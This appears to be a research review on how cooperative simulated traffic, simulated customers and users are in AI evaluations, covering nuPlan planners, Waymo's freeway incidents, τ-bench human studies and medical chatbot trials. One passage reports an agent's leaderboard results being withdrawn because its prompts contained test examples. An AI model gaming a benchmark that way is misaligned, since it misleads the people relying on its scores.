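Hagedorn and colleagues used SMART instead of IDM to control the other cars in nuPlan. SMART is a neural network that predicts each vehicle's next half-second of movement from the scene around it. They tested 13 published planners, without retraining them, on a standard set of 1,090 scenarios and a hard set of 280. The table shows seven of the planners, with the human driver's recorded path for comparison. The replay scores come from earlier publications.

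| Planner | Method | Standard: replay | Standard: IDM | Standard: SMART | Hard: IDM | Hard: SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Trial and error in simulation | 94 | 93 | 90 | 85 | 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 | 93 | 89 | 76 | 74 |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 93 | 87 | 84 | 76 | 69 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 90 | 83 | 78 | 68 | 63 |
| IDM planner | Rules | 76 | 77 | 77 | 62 | 55 |
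| PlanTF | Imitation | 85 | 77 | 72 | 59 | 58 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 50 | 55 | 53 | 37 | 38 |
| Human's recorded path | | 94 | 80 | 76 | 69 | 64 |

On the standard set, 12 of the 13 planners lost points and the IDM planner's score stayed level. Pure imitation planners lost about five points on average, and rule-based planners lost two. On the hard set, the imitation planners lost about three points and the rule-based planners lost four and a half.

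Replacing IDM traffic with SMART hardly changes the order of the planners in Hagedorn and colleagues' figures, although they conclude that IDM traffic distorts the ranking. On the standard set, CaRL moves from a three-way tie for first place to a one-point lead, and two weak planners near the bottom swap places. On the hard set, PlanTF overtakes the IDM planner and Diffusion Planner overtakes GameFormer, a planner based on game theory. Hagedorn and colleagues present CaRL's lead over PDM-Closed on the hard set as a main result, but that lead was nine points with IDM traffic and eight with SMART. The hard set consists of the scenarios in which PDM-Closed did worst, which handicaps it in any comparison.

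Planners improved in some scenarios, which the averages don't show. In lane-change scenarios on the standard set, 10 of the 13 planners scored higher with SMART traffic than with IDM traffic. The IDM planner gained about nine points in these scenarios and 12 in pick-up and drop-off areas. Neither the IDM planner nor the IDM cars around it could detect vehicles in the next lane, and vehicles that "appeared" in front of either one caused abrupt braking and collisions. The IDM traffic was therefore responsible for some of the planners' low scores for interacting with other vehicles.

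Another test used 30 lane changes, ten each in light, medium and heavy traffic. CaRL improved from 63 to 69 in light traffic and from 38 to 49 in medium, but fell from 66 to 29 in heavy traffic. PDM-Closed, which often just stays in its lane, fell less in heavy traffic, from 62 to 46. With ten scenarios per level, a single failure can shift a score by up to ten points, so only the largest of these changes are meaningful.

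Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different neural network, and this time the ranking changed. On their hard set, the rule-based PDM-Closed fell from 75 to 67, while PlanTF rose from 60 to 73 and Diffusion Planner from 69 to 76. These two imitation planners took the top two places, which PDM-Closed and a hybrid version of it had held with IDM traffic. Only one of the five purely learned planners lost points.

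The two studies' results differ even for the human's recorded path, whose score fell from 80 to 76 in SMART traffic but rose from 76 to 94 in Peng and colleagues' traffic on a random selection of scenarios. The recorded path can't respond to other cars, so its score measures how well they accommodate someone who drives exactly as the human did. In Peng and colleagues' simulator, only the cars that interact most with the tested car are reactive, and the rest replay their recordings. That probably keeps each scene close to the original, which would suit planners that imitate recorded drivers. Diffusion Planner may have a further advantage, because it and the traffic model use the same kind of neural network. Karnchanachari and colleagues raised the same concern about the IDM planner in IDM traffic.

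Learned traffic models thus differ in how cooperative they are, and a planner's score with one may not carry over to another. SMART resembles real traffic more closely than the IDM does. Over eight seconds, its cars end up on average 0.75 metres off the recorded paths, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. But the recordings contain few cases of the tested car behaving strangely, which is when other cars' reactions matter most. *ReactSim-Bench* addresses this with 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from the recording and the traffic model has to respond. None of the rescoring studies compared its scores with the same planners' performance on a road.

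### Polite traffic that gets in the way

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained one network to drive in many styles and used it to produce aggressive, normal and cautious traffic. They also tested planners with IDM, SMART and replayed cars. The scores below are for 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's public driving data. They are not comparable with nuPlan scores, because here a planner that fails to reach its goal gets zero.

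| Planner | IDM | SMART | Replay | Aggressive | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM (rules) | 24 | 30 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Self-play | 45 | 47 | 37 | 46 | 40 |
| PDM and self-play combined | 57 | 63 | 52 | 53 | 39 |

All five planners in the study did worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic. Cautious drivers go slowly and leave large gaps, and PDM, which cannot change lanes, gets stuck behind them. A driver who gives way to everyone is not cooperative in the sense used here if the tested car cannot reach its goal.

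Compared with IDM traffic, SMART traffic raised all five scores in these busy scenes and lowered all five in 1,000 randomly chosen scenes. This fits Hagedorn and colleagues' finding that IDM cars make routine driving look easier than it is and some negotiations look harder. The planners' ranking also depended on how the other cars drove. In the random scenes, PDM beat the self-play planner in IDM, SMART and replayed traffic, but lost to it in aggressive, normal and cautious traffic.

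The self-play planner learned by controlling every car in the scene, so it practised only with copies of itself. It scored 59 in test traffic trained by the same method, where its rate of at-fault collisions was close to zero. The rate was roughly ten times higher or more in IDM traffic, and training for up to 100 billion steps did not close the gap. It was highest with replayed cars. Some of those collisions may have happened because the replayed cars could not brake, and the study does not separate them from the planner's own errors.

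A planner can also estimate during a drive how much other drivers are cooperating. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that makes two forecasts for each nearby car, one that assumes the driver will respond to the planner's moves and one that doesn't. If the car's movement fits the second forecast better, the planner relies less on the driver's response and becomes more conservative.

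### Waymo's record on the road

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far more driverless experience than any simulation study can draw on. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June of that year. It found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On those miles the cars met courteous, distracted and aggressive drivers in the proportions found on real streets, and the result did not depend on a traffic model. It is therefore good evidence about the average encounter, although it depends on which human drivers the company counted as comparable. It does not include a separate rate for encounters with uncooperative drivers, and if such drivers are rare, that rate could be high even when the overall rate is low.

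A crash count also doesn't measure how often somebody else braked in time. Human drivers benefit from the same help, so comparing robotaxis' crash rate with theirs is fairer than looking at the robotaxis' rate alone. The comparison would still be misleading if people treated robotaxis differently, for instance by giving them extra room or by cutting in because they expect the car to yield.

In the same year, Waymo reviewed six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports 13 incidents in total in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, after which the company suspended freeway driving and recalled about 4,000 cars. Waymo began to resume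 freeway rides on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 in California, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, calling their operation "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass a police traffic break, in which officers slow the vehicles behind them.

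Waymo says that the events behind the ban caused no collisions or injuries, according to Fortune. If so, they would not increase a count of injury crashes, however dangerous they were for the road crews. The ban is therefore compatible with the 82% figure. The reports don't include how many closures the cars handled correctly, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

The closures are weak evidence about uncooperative surroundings. A road crew is non-cooperative at most, since it pursues its own work but puts up signs to help human drivers. NHTSA's report describes cars that did not recognise the signs, a failure that nuPlan would miss because its simulator gives the planner a list of labelled objects. The traffic break is closer to a test of cooperation, because the patrol car was holding its position on purpose and would not make way for anyone.

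## Customer-service agents and simulated customers

A company that lets an AI agent handle refunds or flight changes needs to know how often the agent gets them right. Most tests of such agents use a simulated customer. Like the reactive cars in a driving simulator, this customer responds to the agent, and the way it behaves affects the agent's score. Unlike in the driving studies, researchers have also rerun the same tasks with people in place of the simulated customers.

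### How τ-bench works

Most of this research uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. The test has two imaginary businesses, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50.

Each task begins with a card describing the customer. In one task, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight, he wants to exchange only the thermostat. The model that plays Rossi sees this card, but the agent does not. The agent has the shop's written policy and tools for looking up and changing database records.

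The two models then exchange messages. Between messages the agent uses its tools, perhaps to find Rossi's account, read his order and list the keyboards in stock. When Rossi has what he wants, the model playing him sends a stop signal. A program compares the final database with the correct one, which the task's writers worked out in advance, and the agent fails if the two databases differ. If the customer asked for information, such as the size of a refund, the program also searches the agent's messages for the expected text.

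This simulated customer is cooperative in several ways. Its facts are correct, and it stays until the job is done. Its instructions tell it to reveal details gradually, but it cannot decide that it no longer wants the exchange, as Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*.

Yao and colleagues also introduced a reliability measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

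In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a later version, the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through a repair, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training such agents. Sierra has since added a voice version and one in which the agent must search a company's scattered documents.

### The same tasks with 451 people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

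The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the 27 general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The largest cooperation gap is therefore 14 points, and the typical gap is smaller. The agent scored below 63.6% with each of the other four models, which their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation.

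Zhou and colleagues counted features of the customers' messages and grouped them into four measures. Communication style covers length, politeness and variety. Information pattern covers how much the customer reveals and how early. Clarification includes doubt, certainty and questions, and error reaction includes annoyance, accusations and changes of plan. The table gives one or two examples of each measure, with figures for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and UserLM-8B, one of the four specialised models.

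| Measure | Feature | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| | Messages with a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Order numbers, emails and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| | Messages expressing certainty | 1.0% | 10.6% (UserLM-8B) |
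| Error reaction | Messages that change the plan | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent failed to find the account. The person tried again with a user name and later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight turns, compared with three when GPT-4o played the customer. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences, said without being asked that it did not remember the order number, and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

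In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The person playing the customer wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, without explanation. GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised and asked for help finding the right booking, but also approved three extra bags on the wrong one. GPT-4o can also express uncertainty theatrically, as when it played a customer whose details did not match and wrote that it might be "cursed with bad luck today".

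Zhou and colleagues score how closely a model matches people on a feature by doubling the smaller of the two figures, dividing by the sum of both and multiplying by 100, so identical figures score 100. GPT-4o scored 48 for politeness and 7 for short messages. The User-Sim Index averages six numbers: the four measures, how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's, and how closely the agent's success rates with the model match those it has with people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index of any model, 76.0. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants with one another. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

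Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information and put up with errors. Their figures only partly support this explanation. For each simulated customer, they averaged the difference between the agent's success rate with it and with people across five levels of task difficulty. The average difference was 11.9 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, the most humanlike model. It was 8.1 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose index was only 60.3, and this was as small as the difference between two groups of people. So a model can write very unlike a person and still produce about the same success rate as people do. UserLM-8B put more details into each message than people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it.

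The researchers also tried to make a simulated customer more realistic through prompting. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors, then reran 50 of the tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11% on those tasks. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the error in the success rates grew from 18 points to 29. One prompt on 50 tasks doesn't prove that prompting can't work, but the features clearly don't change independently of one another.

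Training models to play customers has had mixed results. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants look substantially worse when the simulated users are models trained on real users' messages, and takes this as a sign that the usual simulated users are too cooperative. But a lower score is weak evidence of realism, because it can also result from poor role-playing. Zhou and colleagues explain the low scores they found with four specialised models this way. UserLM-8B, for example, sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

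Training on a company's own conversations seems to work better. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecoms company. Sixteen colleagues compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real. They rated the best small model's conversations almost as realistic as the real ones, and GPT-4o mini's as the least realistic. But a classifier could still tell the best model's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time. Veyret and colleagues suggest that each simulated chat may be plausible even though the set as a whole is unrepresentative. The same caution applies to the complaint-handling test *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), where people with service experience rated the simulated customers 4.12 out of 5 for realism.

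### When customers disagree with the grader

After each conversation, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful and about a third of the officially passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants were therefore about as likely to report success after an official failure as after an official pass.

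The customers' judgments may be wrong, since they had no copy of the correct final database. A customer may leave content even though the refund went to the wrong card. But the program accepts only one final state, so it fails a conversation in which the agent offers a sensible alternative and the customer takes it. The program can also pass an agent for refusing a request that the policy forbids. When participants reported that the agent had clearly explained such a refusal, the program had passed the agent in 81% of cases, even though these customers left without what they came for.

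A simulated customer's opinion is not a reliable measure of how well an agent performed. As a judge, GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter than people about whether the task was complete, but far more generous about how human the agent seemed and whether it would use the agent again. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of simulated users' verdicts, deliberately weakened an agent in several ways and found that apparent satisfaction often accompanied failure. Its "satisfied-but-failed" rate was 67% with GPT-5.4 as the customer and 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both people and models can therefore be pleased with service that left the wrong entry in the database. The success rates in the rest of this section all come from automatic checks for a prescribed result, such as the correct database entry, and reaching that result is only part of serving a customer well.

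### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked which tasks simulated customers get wrong. They had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times in each shop task, then chose 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then played the customer in those tasks with the same agent.

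The agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers, a figure fixed by the choice of tasks, and 45.2% of the time with the US participants. This average gap was small because large errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On moderately hard tasks, it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers and 39.0% of the time with people.

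How the researchers selected tasks explains some of the first error. They picked the hardest tasks because all five simulated runs had failed, and five more runs would probably have included a success or two. The second error is harder to explain by chance. GPT-4o succeeded on 68% of all the shop tasks with simulated customers, so if tasks that happened to come out at 60% were run again, their success rate should, if anything, have gone up. But each level contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of a difference.

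Seshadri and colleagues also found that the results differed between White participants who mostly speak Standard American English and Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| US participants | Success rate, Standard American English | Success rate, AAVE |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 50.6% | 39.4% |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% |

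The simulated 50% was almost exactly right on average for speakers of Standard American English, but 11 points too high for AAVE speakers. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Race and dialect coincide in this design, so dialect alone may not explain the gap. The figure for the oldest AAVE group is the least certain because the group had only 22 members. Among participants aged 18 to 34, differences between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

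The AAVE speakers asked about as many questions as the other US participants and were just as polite, so it would be a stretch to call them less cooperative. But the agent took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, in 39.0% of their conversations, compared with 25.2% for the other US participants. A customer's wording can make the task harder for one agent and not for another. In the terms used earlier, that is a difference in the data, and the customer has no reason to fix it.

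An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues ran all 115 shop tasks with different models as the customer, the same GPT-4o agent scored between 67.0% and 75.9%. The variation persists with newer models. In *GAUGE*, the same set of weakened agents averaged 0.21 out of 1 with GPT-5.4 as the customer and 0.32 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*AppWorld-UL* (2026) is the main exception. It tests an agent that works with a person's apps and asks that person questions. With an agent built on GPT-5.5, scores had a standard deviation of only 2.2 points across the models used to simulate the user. Even so, the agent scored five points higher when GPT-5 played the user than when GPT-4.1 did. Simulated users vary in how cooperative they are, as learned traffic does in driving evaluations.

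### How well the "easy mode" conclusion holds up

The participants in both studies were playing a part, which could bias the human scores either way. A real customer knows what she wants, while a participant has to remember a paragraph describing someone else's wishes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated customers. Some of the human mistakes may have come from failing to follow the assigned role, which a real customer would not have to do. If so, the agent would do better with real customers than it did in the study, and the true cooperation gap would be smaller.

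Other features of the studies have the opposite effect. Participants lose no money when a refund goes wrong, and they are paid to finish the conversation. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which the participant had played the part badly or filled in the survey carelessly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 15, six of which a researcher considered acceptable. This filter probably also removed some of the least helpful customers.

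Chen avoided role-play by using 2,790 real sales chats from a Chinese matchmaking service, between an AI agent and parents looking for a partner for their child. The parent paid in 793 of them. Chen took a sample of the chats and, at several points in each, gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the parent's next message. Another model then classified the real and generated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

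For parents who eventually paid, the invented messages matched the real ones closely. For those who did not, the simulated parents were too interested:

| Messages from parents who did not buy | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering the purchase | 21.9% | 40.1% |

Real parents said they were busy and stopped replying, whereas simulated ones asked about the price. Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient made its messages less eager overall, but it then showed too little interest in buying in the conversations that had ended in a purchase. The difference between the two groups hardly changed.

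This is the best evidence that simulated customers are too willing, even compared with people who have something at stake. However, it concerns sales, where losing interest is a normal outcome, whereas a traveller whose flight has been cancelled can't walk away from the airline so easily. Chen also measured single messages, not an agent's success rate, so the study has no figure comparable to the 63.6%.

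Each of the two human studies used one agent. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and five models as the customer, and the models ranked largely the same on the index. But no people talked to that agent, so the repeat doesn't measure the agent's cooperation gap. A stronger agent might recover more easily from a vague or curt customer, and GPT-5.2 was several releases old by the end of 2026.

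τ-bench also has known faults. An audit of AI benchmarks had found defects in its tasks and scoring before Zhou and colleagues ran their study, and Sierra has since adopted corrections from users. Separately, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because its prompts contained examples from the test.

Zhou and colleagues argue that faulty tasks matter less to their comparison because people and models did the same ones. That holds if a fault makes a task impossible for everyone, but some faults may favour the simulated customer. If the grader accepts only one of two reasonable outcomes, a model that sticks to its card will probably lead the agent to the expected one, while a person may settle for the other. If this happened often, we would expect people to consider a large share of the "failed" conversations successful,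 as they did. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore come from the grader, and repeating the human study on the corrected tasks would help show how much.

### Customers who are unhelpful on purpose

People differ from simulated customers in many ways at once, so the human studies cannot tell which habit costs the agent most. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, changed one habit at a time. They started with a cooperative simulated customer and made four variants:

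- One asks for services that the agent cannot provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat selection.
- One wanders off topic, for instance by asking what to see at the destination, and complains if the agent ignores this.
- One becomes impatient when the agent fails or takes too long, with insults, threats or demands to hurry.
- One sends incomplete messages, either very short ones like "Book train, 2" or ones cut off in the middle.

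An agent that never learns the travel date will fail, however polite the customer is. To exclude such cases, Shim and colleagues split each card into separate pieces of information and used a second model to track which pieces the customer had conveyed. If the customer tried to leave early, the program made it supply the rest. If a message was cut off, the missing part went back on the list of information to convey. The researchers reran any conversation in which a final check found information still missing.

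They tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, an older collection of conversations about trains, taxis, hotels and restaurants. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over four attempts.

| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable service | Off topic | Impatient | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiWOZ** | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
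| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| **τ-bench** | | | | | |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
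| Llama 3.1 70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |

Off-topic talk reduced the agents' success rate the most, on average by 29% relative to their rate with cooperative customers. When agents were also chatting, they more often failed to make the booking at all. Incomplete messages reduced the success rate by about 18%, requests for unavailable services by 12% and impatience by 11%. GPT-4.1 mini did almost as well with impatient customers as with cooperative ones, and GPT-4.1 nano did slightly better with impatient customers on MultiWOZ.

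The agents that did perform worse with impatient customers tended to apologise too much. Shim and colleagues ended every conversation after 30 steps, counting both messages and tool calls. An apology uses up a step without advancing the booking, and the delay gives the customer another reason to be angry. The limit also matters with off-topic customers, whose remarks GPT-4.1 nano often ignored. This led the customers to complain, and the agent then ran out of steps. Without the limit, some of these agents might have finished eventually, though a real customer might not have waited.

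The variant in which customers ask for unavailable services is the hardest to interpret as a cooperation gap. Shim and colleagues added three requests to each card, so the agent had more work as well as a less helpful customer. By the distinction drawn earlier, much of that 12% comes from the harder task. The other three variants did not change the task, and the agent always eventually received the information on the card. In that respect, even these customers were more dependable than some of the people in Seshadri and colleagues' study.

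Two customer habits together can lower an agent's score by more than the sum of their separate effects. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1 mini lost three points when the customer went off topic and between four and five when the customer sent incomplete messages. When the customer did both, the agent lost almost 17 points, falling from 92.7% to 76.1%. It still scored 87.6% when the researchers only described the two habits in the customer's prompt, as most test designers would. People who compared the two kinds of simulated customer preferred the more elaborate one about 70% of the time.

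All five agents are older and mostly small, and the strongest was also the most robust, so the best models of 2026 would probably lose less performance when a customer chats about sightseeing. But none of the newer studies here tested such a model with each habit separately, and the GPT-5.2 results show only the combined effect of all the differences between people and simulated customers.

### Training agents on unhelpful customers

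Many companies train a small model on their own tasks because it is cheaper to run than a large one. Shim and colleagues trained small models on successful MultiWOZ conversations between GPT-4.1 mini and cooperative customers. Before training, most of the small models succeeded less than 4% of the time. Afterward, they succeeded more than 90% of the time with cooperative customers but improved much less with unhelpful ones, a weakness that a company would miss if it tested its agent only with cooperative customers.

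Adding conversations with the four unhelpful customers in equal numbers closed much of the gap for one of these models, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Customer in the test | Trained on cooperative customers only | Unhelpful customers added equally | More incomplete messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 91.6 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| Unavailable service | 61.2 | 85.7 | 85.7 |
| Off topic | 83.1 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
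| Impatient | 85.1 | 89.6 | 87.6 |
| Incomplete | 73.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| **Average** | **78.8** | **86.9** | **86.6** |

These gains did not make the agent worse with cooperative customers. Giving more weight to incomplete messages improved the agent's score on them, left the score for unavailable services unchanged and slightly lowered the other three. The right mix therefore depends on which customers a business has and which failures would harm it most.

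The same program simulated the unhelpful customers in training and in this test, so the table cannot show whether the gains extend to people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant to ask useful questions of simulated users, some of them impatient, and part of what it learned carried over to real participants. However, the participants' patience worked differently from the simulated users'. They answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had told it enough.

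Training agents on simulated customers who behave differently from real ones could also be harmful. In Chen's sales chats, 75% of simulated parents considered the purchase after a sales pitch, compared with 45% of real parents. An agent rewarded for its effect on simulated parents would learn that pitching works much better than it does on real ones.

### Customers on the telephone

A caller can be hard to serve without meaning to be. Sierra built τ-voice, a voice version of its text-based test with the same tasks, tools, policies and grader. The simulated caller speaks aloud and can interrupt, and the designers can add an accent, background noise or poor phone-line audio.

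According to *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild*, QCon AI's announcement of a conference talk on the test, GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text. Leading voice agents completed 31–51% with clean sound and 26–38% in realistic conditions. Most of the drop was therefore between text and clean speech, but it is hard to attribute to speech alone because the voice agents used different models from the text agent.

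The further drop in realistic conditions reflects both changes in the data, such as noise and accents, and a change in the caller's behaviour, namely interruptions. A test that added only the interruptions would measure a cooperation gap, but the published ranges cover all these changes together.

The best result for voice agents rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. The later figure is 79% of what text agents achieve. Every company's voice agent still did worse with noise, accents and interruptions.

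## Medical chatbots used by members of the public

A medical chatbot usually has no record to check, so it has to rely on what the user types, whereas a customer-service agent can look up an order that the customer describes badly. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys suggesting that one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, but most tests of medical knowledge don't include a user.

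### From an exam case to a typed message

Many of these tests give the model a written case, in which a doctor has already gathered the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) uses difficult teaching cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. One concerns a 29-year-old woman in hospital with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around the tonsils. Antimicrobial drugs have not helped, and further questions show that the likely cause is cancer.

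Before she went to hospital, the same woman might have typed something like this invented message:

> throat has been sore for ages and it feels fat on one side?? doctor gave me antibiotics but they're doing nothing. bit of blood when i brushed my teeth, prob nothing. work has been really stressful, could it just be that

Most of the facts are still there, but they are harder to use. "For ages" could mean five days or five weeks. She explains away the bleeding and writes as much about her job as about her throat. Her final question invites an answer about stress. In the exam case, somebody has removed the irrelevant details and worded the rest to point towards the right textbook chapter.

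Under the rule given earlier, she is less cooperative because she leaves out when the pain began and which antibiotic she took. Leaving out that the swelling surrounds the tonsil doesn't make her less cooperative, because she can't know that until somebody examines her.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and his colleagues studied what happens when members of the public message a chatbot themselves. Between August and October 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, with conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other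 doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups had a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers. An answer about conditions counted as correct if at least one of the conditions named was on the doctors' list.

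Bean and colleagues also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same two questions directly, 600 times per model. The scenarios used everyday language and included irrelevant details about diet and lifestyle, so they were less helpful than a typical exam case. But the model received every fact at once, accurately stated, along with the exact question to answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
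|---|---|---|---|
| **Relevant condition** | | | |
| Named by the model, given the scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named by the participant afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Right level of care** | | | |
| Chosen by the model, given the scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Chosen by the participant afterwards | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

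On identifying conditions, participants scored at least 56 points below the model they were using. On choosing the level of care, they scored at least 20 points below GPT-4o and 11 below Command R+. The difference with Llama 3 could have been due to chance, since that model chose the right level less than half the time even when given the whole scenario.

The scoring probably exaggerates the difference in identifying conditions. Wrong guesses were not penalized, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances of a match. The comparison for level of care is fairer because everyone had to choose one option.

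The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users. Across all groups, about 43% of answers about the level of care were right, compared with 20% for guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The control group was better at naming relevant conditions, with odds 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups combined, which implies that it succeeded somewhat under 50% of the time. It was also more likely to name the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

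The study used only ten scenarios, so these percentages could change considerably with another set of illnesses. The researchers registered the comparison between groups of people in advance, but added the tests of the models alone later. They also replaced 98 participants because the models had failed to respond, a fault that real users would have had to put up with.

### Where the right answers were lost

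On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 points below their score when given the full scenario. Participants' answers scored at least another 34 points lower. If participants had picked up a relevant condition whenever the model mentioned one, their score would have at least doubled, but it would still have been far below the models' score with the full scenario.

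To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several people mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's likely responses. One seems to have held back facts on purpose to check the model's suggestions against them, which is a reasonable test but makes it harder for the model to give good advice.

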